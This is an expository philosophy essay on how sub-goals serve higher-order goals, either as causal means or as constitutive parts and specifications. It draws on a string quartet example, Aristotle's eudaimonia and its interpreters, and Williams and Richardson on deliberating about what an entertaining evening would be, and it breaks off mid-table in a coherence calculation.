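# Constitutive and means-end relations between goals: when lower-order goals make up a higher-order goal

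## Two ways in which one goal can serve another

A higher-order goal is a goal that other goals of the same agent serve. The agent holds each of these sub-goals, or lower-order goals, at least partly for the sake of the higher-order goal. A sub-goal can serve a higher-order goal in two ways. In what philosophers call the means-end or instrumental relation, the sub-goal helps cause the higher-order goal to come about, as buying a ticket helps a person see a play. In the constitutive relation, reaching the sub-goal is part or all of reaching the higher-order goal, as watching the second act is part of seeing the play. The distinction goes back to Aristotle, and it matters when people choose, rank or give up sub-goals.

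Suppose a string quartet wants to give a concert on Saturday. The four players plan everything together, so they can be treated as a single agent. Their rehearsals during the week are a means, because they make a good performance more likely but are not part of the concert. On Saturday the cellist plays the cello line. Playing it is a part of giving the concert, meaning a sub-goal that makes up the higher-order goal together with others. The players also have to decide what to play, and they choose Haydn. Playing Haydn is a specification of giving a concert, a more definite version of the vaguer goal.

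The air in the hall is an enabling condition of the concert. The players cannot achieve their goal without it, since there would be no sound and no living audience, but it is not part of what they achieve. Usually an enabling condition is nobody's goal. If the ventilation failed, however, someone would take on the goal of getting air into the hall, and opening the windows would then be an ordinary means.

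Parts and specifications are both constitutive, and they are easy to confuse. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, separates them with an example about clothes. Putting on a suit is one way of being well dressed, while putting on a tie is part of putting on a suit. Schmidtz's main example is a two-mile run. A person might want the run for its own sake, for the sake of health, or because the run will be this morning's aerobic exercise. "Get some exercise" is too general to act on until the person picks a form of exercise, and "give a concert" is too general in the same way.

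The terms "means" and "constitutivism" can confuse readers of this literature. Many philosophers use "means" more broadly, for whatever helps to bring an end about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives as examples flicking a switch to light a room, playing one measure of a sonata, registering for a conference, and vaccinating against a disease that might interrupt the school year. In that usage the cello part is a means too, though philosophers dispute whether parts really are a kind of means. The narrower sense, in which a means is a cause, keeps means-end relations distinct from constitutive ones. "Constitutivism" is different from the constitutive relation between goals. Katsafanas, in *Constitutivism*, defines it as the view that agents become committed to fundamental norms merely by acting.

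### Four tests

Four questions help with doubtful cases. None of them is reliable alone, and they go wrong in different places.

One test is whether the end comes later, as an effect, but timing alone is an unreliable guide. The quartet rehearses on Tuesday and performs on Saturday, whereas the cellist plays the cello part during the concert itself. Yet parts often come one after another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* illustrates the philosopher Candace Vogler's account of action with a recipe in which the cook chops hazelnuts, slices persimmons, adds watercress and tosses everything with dressing. The chopping ends well before there is a salad, but it is still part of making one. Likewise, the first movement of the Haydn is part of the performance even though it ends before the performance does. A means can also take effect while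 its end is happening. When the first violinist nods to keep the players together, the nod works during that same bar. The test therefore depends on the words "as an effect", and it gives little help to someone who cannot tell whether a sub-goal causes the end or is part of it.

Another test is whether a sub-goal would lose its point if the end came about some other way. If the players woke on Saturday already able to play the Haydn perfectly, a last rehearsal would be pointless. They would still have to play the cello part, because a performance without it would be a performance of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a case that supports the point about means. A doctor is sure to give a drug that will relieve a patient's pain. A second drug would combine with the first and so help cause the relief, but the relief will come anyway. Any drawback to the second drug,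 however small, seems enough to decide against it, which suggests that the doctor has no reason to give it at all. Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, doubts this style of argument. Perhaps the end supports doing nothing exactly as strongly as it supports acting, in which case any small drawback would tip the balance without showing that there was no reason to act. On either view, the superfluous means has no advantage over doing nothing, which is all the test requires.

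The test breaks down for specifications. Playing Haydn is constitutive of the concert, yet if the quartet gave a Mozart concert instead, the plan to play Haydn would lose its point, just as an unneeded rehearsal does. Schmidtz's runner can likewise switch to a stationary bicycle, and may decide by asking which is easier on the knees and whether the noise will bother the neighbours. The test also gives the wrong result when people want the means for its own sake, since players who enjoy rehearsing may carry on with nothing left to learn. Richardson (1992), writing about Aristotle, takes what-if questions of this sort to show how ends guide action more than where the ends' value comes from, which seems about right.

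Another check, probably the most useful of the four, is whether success at the sub-goal already counts as achieving some of the end. If a burst pipe closes the hall on Saturday afternoon, after a week of excellent rehearsals, the quartet has given none of its concert. If the pipe stops the performance at the interval, the audience has heard half of it. The check fails for wholes that do not come in portions. If the cellist plays every note while the other three sit silent, the cello part has gone perfectly, but nobody has heard a quarter of a string quartet. Michael Thompson, another philosopher whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, makes a related point from grammar. "I made a salad" implies that at some time there was a salad, but "I was making a salad" does not, since a phone call may have interrupted the cook. Loose talk can produce the opposite mistake by making a means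 sound like part of the end. Players who say after a good rehearsal that they are halfway there mean that the concert is more likely to go well, not that they have given half of it.

Ordinary English does not always show whether one goal is a means to another or helps make it up. The difference is clear when players rehearse in order to give a concert, and when in playing Haydn they are giving one. But "in" and "by" each have more than one use. In *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin tried to use them to separate what a speaker does in saying something (threatening, for example) from what the speaker brings about by saying it (alarming the listener). He found that neither word reliably marks the distinction. When a carpenter drives a nail into the wall by hitting it, "by" introduces a means. When a dentist practises dentistry by inserting a plate, "by" introduces what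 makes the act count as dentistry. "In" can introduce either the part or the whole: a builder is building a house in building a wall, and building a wall in building a house.

Austin also considered the pattern "to do x was to do y". It works for the quartet, since "to play the Haydn was to give the concert" sounds right and "to rehearse was to give the concert" does not. But people also say "to say that was to convince him", although his being convinced is an effect of what was said. Austin called all these formulas "very slippery tests".

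The phrase "in order to" doesn't reliably distinguish constitutive from means-end relations. In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to get water up to a house, and does that to poison the people inside. In those circumstances, moving his arm is working the pump, while the poisoning is something the water has to bring about. We use "to" for both relations. Similarly, a cellist can say she is playing the last movement in order to finish the concert, even though playing it is part of finishing the concert.

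### What the doubt is about

The contrast is sharper in symbols. Write G for the higher-order goal and m for a means. In the simplest version, m raises the probability of G:

P(G given m) > P(G given not-m)

If rehearsing raises the chance of a good concert from 0.4 to 0.9, rehearsing is a means to a good concert. Elson (2019) discusses the general idea as "probabilism about promotion", the view that promoting an outcome is simply raising its probability.

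The term "not-m" causes trouble because there are usually several ways of not doing something. Bedke imagines a writer who will finish a paper with probability 0.75 by staying home, 0.5 by going to the park and 0.25 by going to the movies. If "not going to the park" means the average of the other two options, that average is 0.5, and going to the park is not a means to finishing the paper. If the figure for staying home drops to 0.74, the average drops to 0.495 and the park becomes a means. It is odd for an option to become a means because a better option got slightly worse. Bedke instead compares each act with the worst one available, which makes the park a means in both cases. The inequality can also hold through mere correlation. A boxer may have a "tell", such as a twitch before every punch. The twitch makes a punch more probable in the sense that an opponent could bet on it, but it does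 nothing to land one. Bedke therefore requires that the end be more probable partly in virtue of the act.

For everyday cases, "not-m" is good enough. A larger difficulty is that a part of G also raises the probability of G. For example, playing the cello part raises the chance of a quartet performance from zero. Bedke accepts this and counts an act that constitutes an end as a means to it, excluding only the end itself, because otherwise the reasons for it would count twice. So the inequality does not distinguish rehearsing from playing the cello part. To pick out means in the narrow sense, it needs the further condition that m raises the probability of G by helping to cause G.

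What marks out a part is its place in the account of what G is. Let c1 to cn record how far the quartet has achieved each part. Then the quartet has achieved G to degree

f(c1, ..., cn)

and f comes from the content of the goal. Hours of rehearsal do not appear among the c's. Neither does the air, even though the probability of G without air is zero.

The shape of f also explains why two of the tests can fail. For three pieces on a programme, f might be a plain average, so that playing two of them achieves two thirds of the concert. For the four instrumental lines of a single piece, f is closer to a minimum, and one silent line reduces the whole to zero, which is why the lone cellist had achieved nothing. For alternative specifications of a goal, f is closer to a maximum. A full performance of Haydn achieves the goal, as does a full performance of Mozart, and once the players have given one,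 the other adds nothing. A constitutive sub-goal can therefore lose its point in the same way a means does.

When the players doubt a means, they are unsure about a fact they can investigate. If they wonder whether rehearsing on the morning of a concert sharpens them or tires them out, they can try it a few times, listen to recordings, or ask other quartets. When they doubt whether something is part of their goal, they are unsure what the goal amounts to. They might wonder whether the encore is part of the concert, or whether they would still be giving the concert they set out to give if the cellist fell ill and the others played along with a recording of the cello line. They could know everything about the hall, the recording and the audience's reactions and still disagree. Schmidtz asks whether pursuing an instrumental sub-goal really helps to secure the further end, and whether pursuing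 a constitutive one truly constitutes pursuing that end. Facts such as the cellist's illness can still make the players doubt whether they will manage a part of their goal, but they don't change whether it is a part.

### Both relations at once

A goal can be both a part of another goal and a means to it. Playing the opening movement well is part of giving a good concert. It also settles the players' nerves, which makes a good slow movement more likely. In the notation above, the opening movement contributes to f directly, as c1, and indirectly, through its effect on c2. Players deciding how much care to give it should count both contributions.

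They should also count each only once. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry on a reference site largely about AI alignment, pictures reality as a web of events linked by cause and effect. An event has instrumental value because of what it leads to and terminal value regardless of what follows. The entry warns that adding up all the instrumental values in the web may count the same value twice. Rehearsals fit this picture because they lead to the concert, but the cello part has no obvious place in it, because it is part of the concert rather than a cause of it. Double counting is a risk here too, since adding the value of the concert to the value of each of its four parts counts the music twice.

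A goal can be both instrumental and final, because a final goal is one that an agent wants for its own sake, whether or not the agent also wants it for the sake of something else. The cellist may want to play Haydn both for the love of playing it and for the fee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. The same entry uses "realizer desire" for wanting something as an instance of what one wants for itself. For example, someone who wants to be tolerant may hold back from yelling at a drunk in the street, and holding back is a way of being tolerant rather than a means to it.

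How an agent values a thing is also separate from where its value comes from. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers often conflate the two. "Final" and "instrumental" describe whether people value something for its own sake or for the sake of something else, while "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe whether its value lies in itself or comes from another source. A cellist might treasure a grandparent's old bow for its own sake, and never play with it, although all of its value comes from who owned it.

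## Golf and the good life: parts of an end in Aristotle and his readers

Aristotle held that each person has, or ought to have, a single end for the sake of which they do everything else. He called it *eudaimonia*, which translators usually render as "happiness". Ackrill (1980, first published 1974) suggests in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* that "the best possible life" comes closer, because everyone wants it but people disagree about which life it is.

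Two of Aristotle's remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* conflict with the view that sub-goals serve an end only by causing it. In Book I he says that we choose honour, pleasure, reason and every virtue both for themselves, since we would choose each of them even if nothing came of it, and for the sake of happiness. Wanting something in both ways is consistent, as a cellist can play for love and for the fee. But Aristotle then defines happiness as activity of the soul in accordance with virtue. If "for the sake of" always means "as a cause of", happiness must be something further that brave action produces, which contradicts his definition.

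The other remark comes in Book III, where he says that we deliberate about what is "toward" ends and never about the ends themselves. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to convince. Many English translations render "what is toward the end" as "means". On that reading, Aristotle seems to leave no room for deliberating about what happiness consists in, although he spends much of the *Ethics* working that out.

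Sorabji (1980), in *Aristotle on the Role of Intellect in Virtue*, points out that the Greek word *pros*, "toward", need mean no more than "related to". He also notes that Aristotle seems to distinguish choosing a means from choosing how to do something. A golfer who picks a club and then decides how hard to hit the ball has made one choice of each kind. Many scholars, including David Wiggins, go further and count deciding what the end consists of as deliberation about what is "toward" it.

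Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, objects that if settling what counts as the end is already deliberation about things toward the end, then "deliberation about the end" has no meaning left and the contrast between the two makes no sense. She also notes that when Aristotle investigates happiness, he writes of searching, examining and defining, but never uses his word for deliberating. For Aristotle, deliberation is only one kind of reasoning, confined to what the agent has the power to do, and on Cammack's reading our ends come from nature rather than choice. People can therefore reason about happiness without deliberating about it.

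Aristotle's description of deliberation gives Cammack some support. In it, the deliberator works backwards from the end, asking what would produce it and then what would produce that, until they reach a first cause. Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, considers this account too narrow, because people also have to decide whether an end is worth a shameful means, and Aristotle discusses such choices elsewhere. Still, Cammack's evidence about the verbs is hard to explain away. It bears on whether people deliberate about what the parts of an end are, and much less on whether they deliberate about how to carry out a part. A golfer lining up a putt, for example, is deliberating about how to carry out a part of golf without reconsidering what golf is.

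### What living well consists in

The clearest evidence that Aristotle had the idea of a part of happiness is in the *Eudemian Ethics*. He tells his readers to determine first which goods living well consists in and which are merely necessary for it. Brad Inwood and Raphael Woolf translate his comparison with health as "The necessary conditions of health are not the same as health itself."

He then divides the conditions into two kinds. Breathing, being awake and moving are common to almost everything people do, and without them nothing good or bad would happen to anyone. Eating meat and taking a walk after dinner are more closely connected with one particular goal, good physical condition. In this report's terms, breathing is an enabling condition and the walk is a means, though Aristotle groups them together as things that health does not consist in. He thinks people disagree about happiness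 because some of them mistake its necessary conditions for parts of it. A few pages later he asks whether the parts of the good life are virtue and wisdom themselves or the actions that arise from them.

Golf shows that whether an action is necessary to an activity is a poor guide to whether it is part of that activity. Putting is part of playing most holes, even though a player can finish a hole without it by holing a shot from the fairway. Breathing is necessary throughout but is not part of playing any hole.

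Aristotle makes the same distinction for cities in Book VII, chapter 8 of the *Politics*. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, a city requires property, but property is no part of the city, even though it includes living beings, by which Aristotle means slaves. In the next chapter he says the city also needs farmers, craftsmen and labourers, but he counts only soldiers and those who deliberate about public affairs as its parts. He thus used the distinction to say who belonged to the city and who merely supplied it.

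### Ackrill's argument

Ackrill explains how a person can choose a part for the sake of the whole by starting from the first page of *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*. There, Aristotle distinguishes goals that are activities from goals that are products of an activity, as a ship is the product of shipbuilding. He then ranks the arts, placing bridle-making under riding and riding under generalship, and says that people pursue the goals of the lower art for the sake of the higher one. He adds that this holds whether the goals are activities or products.

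Ackrill finds that last remark puzzling. A rider obviously uses the bridle that the bridle-maker has made, but it is much less obvious how one activity could use another that leaves no product or outcome. He infers that the lower activity must serve the higher one in some different way, and suggests that it does so by being part of it.

His example is golf. A person buys a club to play golf, and the purchase is a preliminary to playing. The same person putts to play golf, but putting is an ingredient of the game, so a putt serves the goal of playing even if nothing results from it. Golf can in turn be an ingredient of a good holiday, and the person then plays golf for the sake of the holiday in the same sense.

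If happiness consists of activities that are ends in themselves, each activity can also be for the sake of happiness. That removes the difficulty about brave action, because acting bravely is part of living well. Ackrill uses the same idea to explain why Aristotle calls happiness the most final end. On his reading, nobody seeks happiness for the sake of anything else because it includes every other final end.

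Ackrill reads Aristotle's remarks on self-sufficiency in the same way. Aristotle says that happiness is not one good among others, because if it were, adding even the smallest good would improve it. Ackrill compares happiness to a breakfast of bacon, eggs and tomatoes. Bacon might be the best of the three to choose, but all three together are a better breakfast than any one of them. Happiness is best in the way that the whole breakfast is.

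The weakest step is the inference that an activity is part of an end because it leaves no product. An activity can leave no object behind and still cause something, as the walk after dinner does. Ackrill's phrase "product or outcome" allows for that, but virtuous actions often have outcomes too. Hirji (2018), in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, notes that Aristotle sometimes describes virtuous actions as ends and sometimes as done for the sake of further ends. It is hard to see why anyone would choose to go into battle with nothing further at stake. A soldier who holds the line may be living well in doing so and may also save the city, so an activity with an outcome can still be part of an end, and lacking an outcome is not what makes an activity a part. May (2000), in *A Developmentalist Interpretation of Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, cites another text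 against Ackrill. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle calls virtue an instrument of the intellect, which suggests that he could accept one activity serving as an instrument of another.

The golf example does not need that step. Golfers really do putt because they want to play golf, whatever Aristotle meant about bridles.

### Inclusive and dominant ends

Ackrill's breakfast example supports the inclusive reading of happiness. The term comes from Hardie, who distinguished two kinds of single end a person might have. An inclusive end is a plan for achieving at least the person's most important objectives as fully and harmoniously as possible. A dominant end is one object that the person puts above everything else. Hardie's examples of dominant ends are Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's devotion to the novel, and he thought very few people live like that.

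Hardie, whose name is often linked with the dominant reading, thought that Aristotle's explicit view made one activity, philosophy, the supreme end. But he considered that view a mistake, and thought that Aristotle in his better moments was "fumbling for" the inclusive view, which Ackrill later attributed to him. Hardie argued that the best life cannot lie in gaining one object and losing all the rest, which would be too much to give up "even for philosophy". He compared the statesman in Aristotle's scheme, who arranges everything so that other people can contemplate, to the bursar of an Oxford or Cambridge college.

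The dispute persists because Aristotle wrote things that favour each side. In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that perfect happiness is theoretical or contemplative activity, the activity of the best thing in us, and he ranks the life of ethical virtue below it. Yet most of the work is about ethical virtue. In Book I he defines happiness as activity in accordance with virtue, and if there are several virtues, with the best and most *teleion* one. This definition can also be read either way, because *teleion* can mean perfect, complete or final. Readers who take it as "most perfect" look for a single virtue and find theoretical wisdom. Ackrill takes it as "complete" and points to a parallel passage in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where Aristotle contrasts whole virtue with a part of virtue.

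In *Aristotle on the Human Good* (1989), Richard Kraut defends a version of the dominant reading and responds to the breakfast example. In the notation from the quartet example, each c is one part of the goal. Both the inclusive reading and Kraut's hold that nobody can improve happiness by adding another good. On the inclusive reading, this is because every good worth having for itself is already among the c's, whereas Kraut holds that other goods are not among the c's at all. In the discussion that May quotes, he says that adding something other than happiness to happiness does not produce more happiness. Both readings fit what Aristotle says about self-sufficiency, so we cannot use that passage to choose between them, though Ackrill's is perhaps the more natural way to take the words "lacking in nothing".

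The readings differ over what a person may give up. Kraut considers someone who gains time for contemplation by neglecting their parents without anyone finding out, and he does not think Aristotle assumed such cases were impossible. If just dealings with one's family matter to happiness only as a means to contemplation, then happiness gives no reason to continue them once they stop helping. If they are part of happiness, the neglectful child has lost some of it, however much time they gain. Many scholars reject the dominant reading because they find the first result so unattractive. That is weak evidence about what Aristotle meant, since he may have held unattractive views, as the passage about cities suggests he did.

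May proposes a position between the two. She argues that nobody can develop or exercise theoretical wisdom without ethical virtue, and that happiness includes activity in accordance with both. On this account, ethical virtue is both a part of happiness and a condition of another part. This makes neglecting one's parents to make time for theoretical wisdom look less worthwhile, since a person who gave up ethical virtue would lose that wisdom too.

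### Kraut's objection to the golf argument

Kraut also objects to the golf argument itself. He argues that the texts do not show that Aristotle thought being part of something was one way of being for its sake. According to May, Kraut bases his own account on Aristotle's examples at the start of the *Ethics*, which are bridles, cavalry and victory. On this account, one thing is for the sake of another when it helps to bring the other about and the other sets a standard for it. Exercise is for the sake of losing weight because it causes weight loss and because the amount a person wants to lose determines how much they should exercise.

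The passages about parts give Kraut some further support. In the *Eudemian Ethics* Aristotle separates the constituents of living well from its conditions, but he does not say there that the constituents are for the sake of the whole. In the *Politics* chapter on the parts of a city, he does say that the builder's art is for the sake of the house, and he gives this as an example of two things that have nothing in common except that one produces what the other receives. He contrasts this causal relation with membership in a whole.

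Kraut holds that ethical virtue is worth choosing for itself even though it is not part of the happiest life. In a 1991 reply, Terence Irwin asks why anyone who does everything for the sake of happiness would choose virtue for itself. This is a real difficulty for Kraut, but it concerns the coherence of his interpretation, and he could say that the difficulty is in Aristotle's own view.

A better reply starts from the definition of happiness and grants Kraut the dominant reading, on which the happiest life consists in contemplation alone. On that reading, an hour of contemplation is part of happiness, not a cause of it. Yet Aristotle says that we do everything for the sake of happiness, and it would be strange to make an exception for a philosopher who contemplates. So even the dominant reading seems to need a non-causal sense of "for the sake of". The part of Kraut's account that concerns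 standards applies easily to this sense too. A golfer judges from the state of the match how boldly to putt, much as a bridle-maker learns from the rider what sort of bridle to make.

A defender of Kraut could answer that Aristotle's list in Book I names reason and the virtues, which are capacities and settled states of character. Having courage helps to cause brave actions, so the causal sense might be enough for that sentence. This answer works less well for pleasure and honour. Richardson reads the sentence differently, as saying that people would seek these goods for themselves alone and would also seek them solely for what they contribute to happiness. "Contribute" can cover both causes and parts. Aristotle probably thought of virtuous activity as part of happiness, at least in Book I. It is much less certain that he ever asked how many ways one thing can be for the sake of another.

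### Whether the view is true

Ackrill's point about golf could be right even if his reading of Aristotle is wrong. It needs some care, though, because an action can be part of a whole without being done for the sake of that whole. Most rounds of golf include bad shots, but nobody hits a bad shot for the sake of playing golf. A person does something for the sake of a whole when they do it because it is part of the whole, which is how Ackrill describes the golfer who putts because they want to play.

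The parts of happiness are harder to identify than the parts of golf. Putting is part of golf because the rules make it so, but no rules settle whether friendship is part of happiness, or whether money can become part of it, as John Stuart Mill thought. Hardie describes the desire for happiness, on the inclusive view, as a desire for the orderly and harmonious satisfaction of one's desires. This gives each person a way to work out what the parts are, but it also means that someone with foolish desires could achieve all the parts and live badly, which Aristotle would not have called happiness.

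Another doubt is whether people act with any such whole in view. Sarah Broadie and John McDowell, writing about Aristotle, attacked the idea that a wise person consults an explicit and comprehensive picture of the good life, which Broadie called the "Grand End". Few good people have such a picture, and they would have to be philosophers to form one. Hacker-Wright (2023), in *Practical Wisdom, Extended Rationality, and Human Agency*, sets aside whether the view is Aristotle's and defends a more modest version, in which people can adopt ends for their own sake as components of happiness without having such a picture, because thinking about one's life as a whole is an ordinary activity.

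His example is Augustine at thirty-one, walking through Milan while preparing a speech full of lies in praise of the emperor. Augustine met a drunken beggar and decided that the beggar was happier, partly because the beggar had earned his wine by wishing people good day. Augustine could compare the two lives without a theory or a view about what the parts of a good life are, because he could see that lying for a living was making him miserable.

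## An entertaining evening: deciding what would count as achieving a goal

People often want something before they know in detail what it would be. Bernard Williams (1980), in *Internal and external reasons*, mentions someone who wants entertainment and has to decide what would make for an entertaining evening. He calls this finding a "constitutive solution". The example takes up one line of a paper about whether a person can have a reason to do something unconnected with anything they care about. Williams thinks claims about such reasons are probably all false. On his view, people find out what reasons they have by deliberating from what already moves them, including their loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion.

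The simplest theory of that sort allows only one form of deliberation, looking for causes of what one wants. Williams considers this much too narrow, because people also look for the most convenient way to get something, fit several wants together by ordering them sensibly, and decide which of two conflicting wants matters more. He lists constitutive solutions last and says little more about them, so it helps to work through a case.

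Suppose two friends, Nadia and Paul, want to have an entertaining evening together on Friday. Paul suggests a film at home. Nadia points out that they do that every week, and Paul realises that he wants to get out of the flat. They settle on a comedy at the theatre, with supper beforehand. So far they have made "an entertaining evening" more definite by choosing an outing and then a play, and they have added a part to it, the supper, without looking for the cause of anything.

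Next they ask whether to buy tickets online or at the door and which bus to catch, which are questions about means. Other steps are harder to classify. Nadia reads that the play is funny but lasts three hours. She can check, within limits, whether it is funny, but whether a three-hour play would still count as an entertaining evening depends partly on what the friends had in mind. The ticket price of £45 each doesn't affect what counts as entertaining, and it matters only because they have other uses for the money.

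*Deliberation and Practical Reason* (Wiggins, 1980) describes how someone who wants an amusing evening or an interesting holiday first looks for a good description of what would satisfy the want. They can look for means only once they have that description, and trouble with the means may send them back to look for a better one. For example, if they decide to see a comedy and it sells out, they have to decide whether another play would do.

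### Deliberating about ends

Aurel Kolnai contradicted Aristotle in the title of his essay *Deliberation Is of Ends*. Williams credits Kolnai with the point that discovering what would cause an end is not yet practical reasoning. Paul could learn that the number 12 bus stops outside the theatre without having any plans for Friday. His reasoning becomes practical when he asks whether to take the bus or pay for a taxi, which means weighing money against comfort, both of which he wants. So even a choice of means can involve ends, though not necessarily the end those means serve.

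Choosing a play involves the original end more directly. Jagannathan (2017), in *The Labors of Wisdom*, explains the difference with a trip to Prague. The traveller's route has to end in Prague, but otherwise it does not depend on what being in Prague is like. If trying to buy a ticket to Warsaw reliably produced a ticket to Prague, the traveller should try to buy one to Warsaw. Nadia and Paul cannot plan like this at first, because they have not yet decided what would count as an amusing Friday. Jagannathan is writing about virtue in Aristotle, and argues that only ends worth choosing for their own sake can shape deliberation from within. An amusing Friday may be a modest example of such an end.

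Wiggins gives two clear examples of means that cause an end, a drug that relieves pain and a cloak that covers the body when one is cold. But whether the cloak is a means or a specification depends on whether the cold person wanted to be warm or to be covered, because wearing a cloak causes warmth but is a way of being covered.

Entertainment is ambiguous in the same way. If the friends wanted only to feel amused, the play was just a means to that feeling, like the painkiller, and they would be just as happy with a pill that gave them the same feeling for three hours at the kitchen table. Most people would probably say that the pill was no substitute for the play, because they wanted to enjoy a play together.

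Richardson gave the most exact account of specification in a 1990 article, *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*. He uses "norm" for ends as well as rules, and sets four conditions for one norm to specify another:

- Both norms are of the same type. An end can specify an end, but a prohibition cannot.
- Anything that would satisfy the more definite norm would also satisfy the vaguer one. If a norm holds only "generally" or "for the most part", Richardson removes that qualification before applying the test.
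- The more definite norm adds something substantial, such as what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom.
- Everything it adds is relevant to the vaguer norm.

"See the comedy on Friday" fails the second condition because the friends could see the comedy, find it dull, and not have an entertaining evening. Strictly, the specification is "have an entertaining evening by seeing the comedy". "See a play" is a convenient abbreviation, but it omits the friends' prediction that the play will entertain them. The same condition rules out buying tickets, which would not by itself satisfy the original goal. It also rules out having supper, which is only part of the evening, so Richardson's conditions cover specifications but not parts.

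The fourth condition excludes "have an entertaining evening by seeing the comedy while the Danube flows east", because the direction of the Danube has nothing to do with the evening. The third condition still allows a specification to mention means. The bus ride may belong in the description of the evening if Nadia loves the top deck of a night bus, but not if she takes the bus only to get to the theatre.

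### The instrumentalist's answer

Instrumentalists hold that people can choose means more or less rationally, but that their ends are neither rational nor irrational. They would naturally reply that Nadia and Paul never reasoned about their end. The two wanted entertainment both before and after they talked. While talking, they learned some facts, such as that another film at home would bore them. Similarly, a shopper who wants a wine to go with fish and learns from the shopkeeper that Muscadet would suit has not changed or even examined the goal.

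Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defends a careful version of this position. To desire something for its own sake, on this account, is roughly to be disposed to feel pleased when picturing it fully and clearly, while sober, awake and undistracted. People can be wrong about what they desire in this sense, and finding out can be hard work. But by reflecting in this way they discover their ends rather than create or remove them. On this view, when Paul pictured another film at home and his heart sank, he discovered that he had never wanted one.

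This version also accounts for the pill case. Fehige says that connecting people to a pleasure machine for life would do them no favour if they had firmly refused it beforehand, because people want things other than pleasure. So he can agree that Nadia and Paul want the play itself as well as the feeling it gives them, as long as he holds that they wanted the play, or something like it, all along.

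Fehige tests the view on a story of Richardson's. A politician plans to help homeless people in order to impress voters. As he thinks about it, he sees how appalling their situation is and ends up wanting to help them whether or not it wins him the election. Richardson says that the politician has adopted a new final end by deliberating. Fehige says that the politician has discovered what his ends already were, and points out that on either account the rational thing for him to do is to help. Fehige then asks what the earlier desire could have consisted in, if someone would stop wanting the thing as soon as they clearly grasped what it was.

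That argument is strong for definite goals but weaker for vague ones. Nobody can fully picture an entertaining evening without filling in what happens, so every full picture is a picture of some specification. Fehige could reply that wanting an entertaining evening just is being disposed to like some of these pictures and not others. But those dispositions may not be settled in advance. If Nadia pictures the comedy first, a quiet supper may seem flat, and if she pictures the supper first, the comedy may seem like a lot of effort. In that case, picturing the options partly creates the desire it was supposed to reveal. Fehige's conditions exclude moods, drugs and stray thoughts, and he could try to exclude the effects of order too, but it is not obvious which order would be undistorted.

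Fehige also considers an objection from Elijah Millgram's book *Practical Induction*, which argues that people keep encountering new things that make their existing desires obsolete, so they have to learn new interests from experience. Suppose that the friends, with no tickets, wander into a room above a pub where strangers are improvising an opera, and love it. Fehige replies that they would have liked the idea beforehand if they had imagined it vividly enough. He adds that even if this is false, the new interest is good for them, and on his view what is good for a person is the satisfaction of their desires. The first reply defends the theory, but it doesn't help anyone choosing on Wednesday, because nobody can vividly imagine an evening they have never thought of.

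The instrumentalist is probably right about some of the steps and wrong about others. Paul's boredom with films was a fact the friends could discover, but it may have been up to them to decide whether three hours was too long.

Parts of Williams's view suit each side. He describes the friends' kind of problem as one that arises "granted that one wants entertainment", which suits the instrumentalist. But he also says that deliberation can add and remove desires, and that imagination can create new ones. He still thinks deliberation must start from a motive the person already has. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and Williams uses him as an example of someone with no motive from which he could reason his way to enlisting. If Owen had wanted to be worthy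 of his family, he could have asked what would count as being worthy, and might have decided that refusing took more courage. A vague motive like this can support reasons that people would not find by asking only what causes what.

### What makes one specification better than another

Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, discusses Aramis, a French public transport system on which government bodies and their contractor, Matra Transport, spent about half a billion francs during the 1970s and 1980s. A traveller would sit down, enter a destination and read a newspaper until the vehicle arrived, with no changes or intermediate stops. If someone said that this was a great idea and we should build it, Millgram would answer "build what?", because the description was too vague for anyone to ask a supplier to bid on a part. Public bodies often start with vague aims like this, as the Swedish government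 did with its environmental objectives.

Millgram challenges those who see specification as reasoning to say what makes one specification better than another. Richardson's four conditions do not help here, because they are satisfied both by "have an entertaining evening by seeing the comedy" and, provided the friends would enjoy it, by "have an entertaining evening by throwing the neighbours' plates out of the window". If nothing counts in favour of one over the other, choosing between them is just picking. The friends cannot choose on grounds of efficiency, because they do not yet have a definite goal to pursue efficiently.

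Richardson answers that a specification is rationally defensible if it increases coherence, meaning that the ends and norms a person accepts on reflection support one another better. Smashing plates conflicts with the friends' wish to stay on good terms with the neighbours, and with their belief that the plates are not theirs. A supper before the play fits with other things they care about, such as good food and seeing each other. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo, 2016) introduces Richardson's approach as a widely praised way of giving ethical theories stability, but the same standard applies to everyday plans like this one.

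Checking whether goals are coherent can also show that some of them need to change. Millgram's thesis, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), argues that learning what the objects of one's desires really are can reveal that the desires conflict, and that reason may then require a person to revise them. Nadia has been abroad for a year, so the friends also want to catch up. When they think about what a comedy involves, they notice that they would be sitting in the dark and not talking.

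But coherence needs a definition. Millgram and Thagard (1996), in *Deliberative coherence*, asked what it is and tried to answer with a computer program for choosing the more coherent plan. Paul Thagard later published a simple definition with Karsten Verbeurgt. We sort the items under consideration into those we accept and those we reject. A pair of items that support each other scores if both end up on the same side, and a pair that conflict scores if they end up on opposite sides:

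coherence = the sum of the weights of all the pairs that score

Suppose the friends are choosing between the comedy and an evening of cards, and give these weights to the relations between their goals and options.

| Pair | Relation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy, entertaining evening | support | 3 |
| Cards, entertaining evening | support | 2 |
| Cards, catching up | support | 2 |
| Comedy, catching up | conflict | 2 |
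| Comedy, cards | conflict | 3 |

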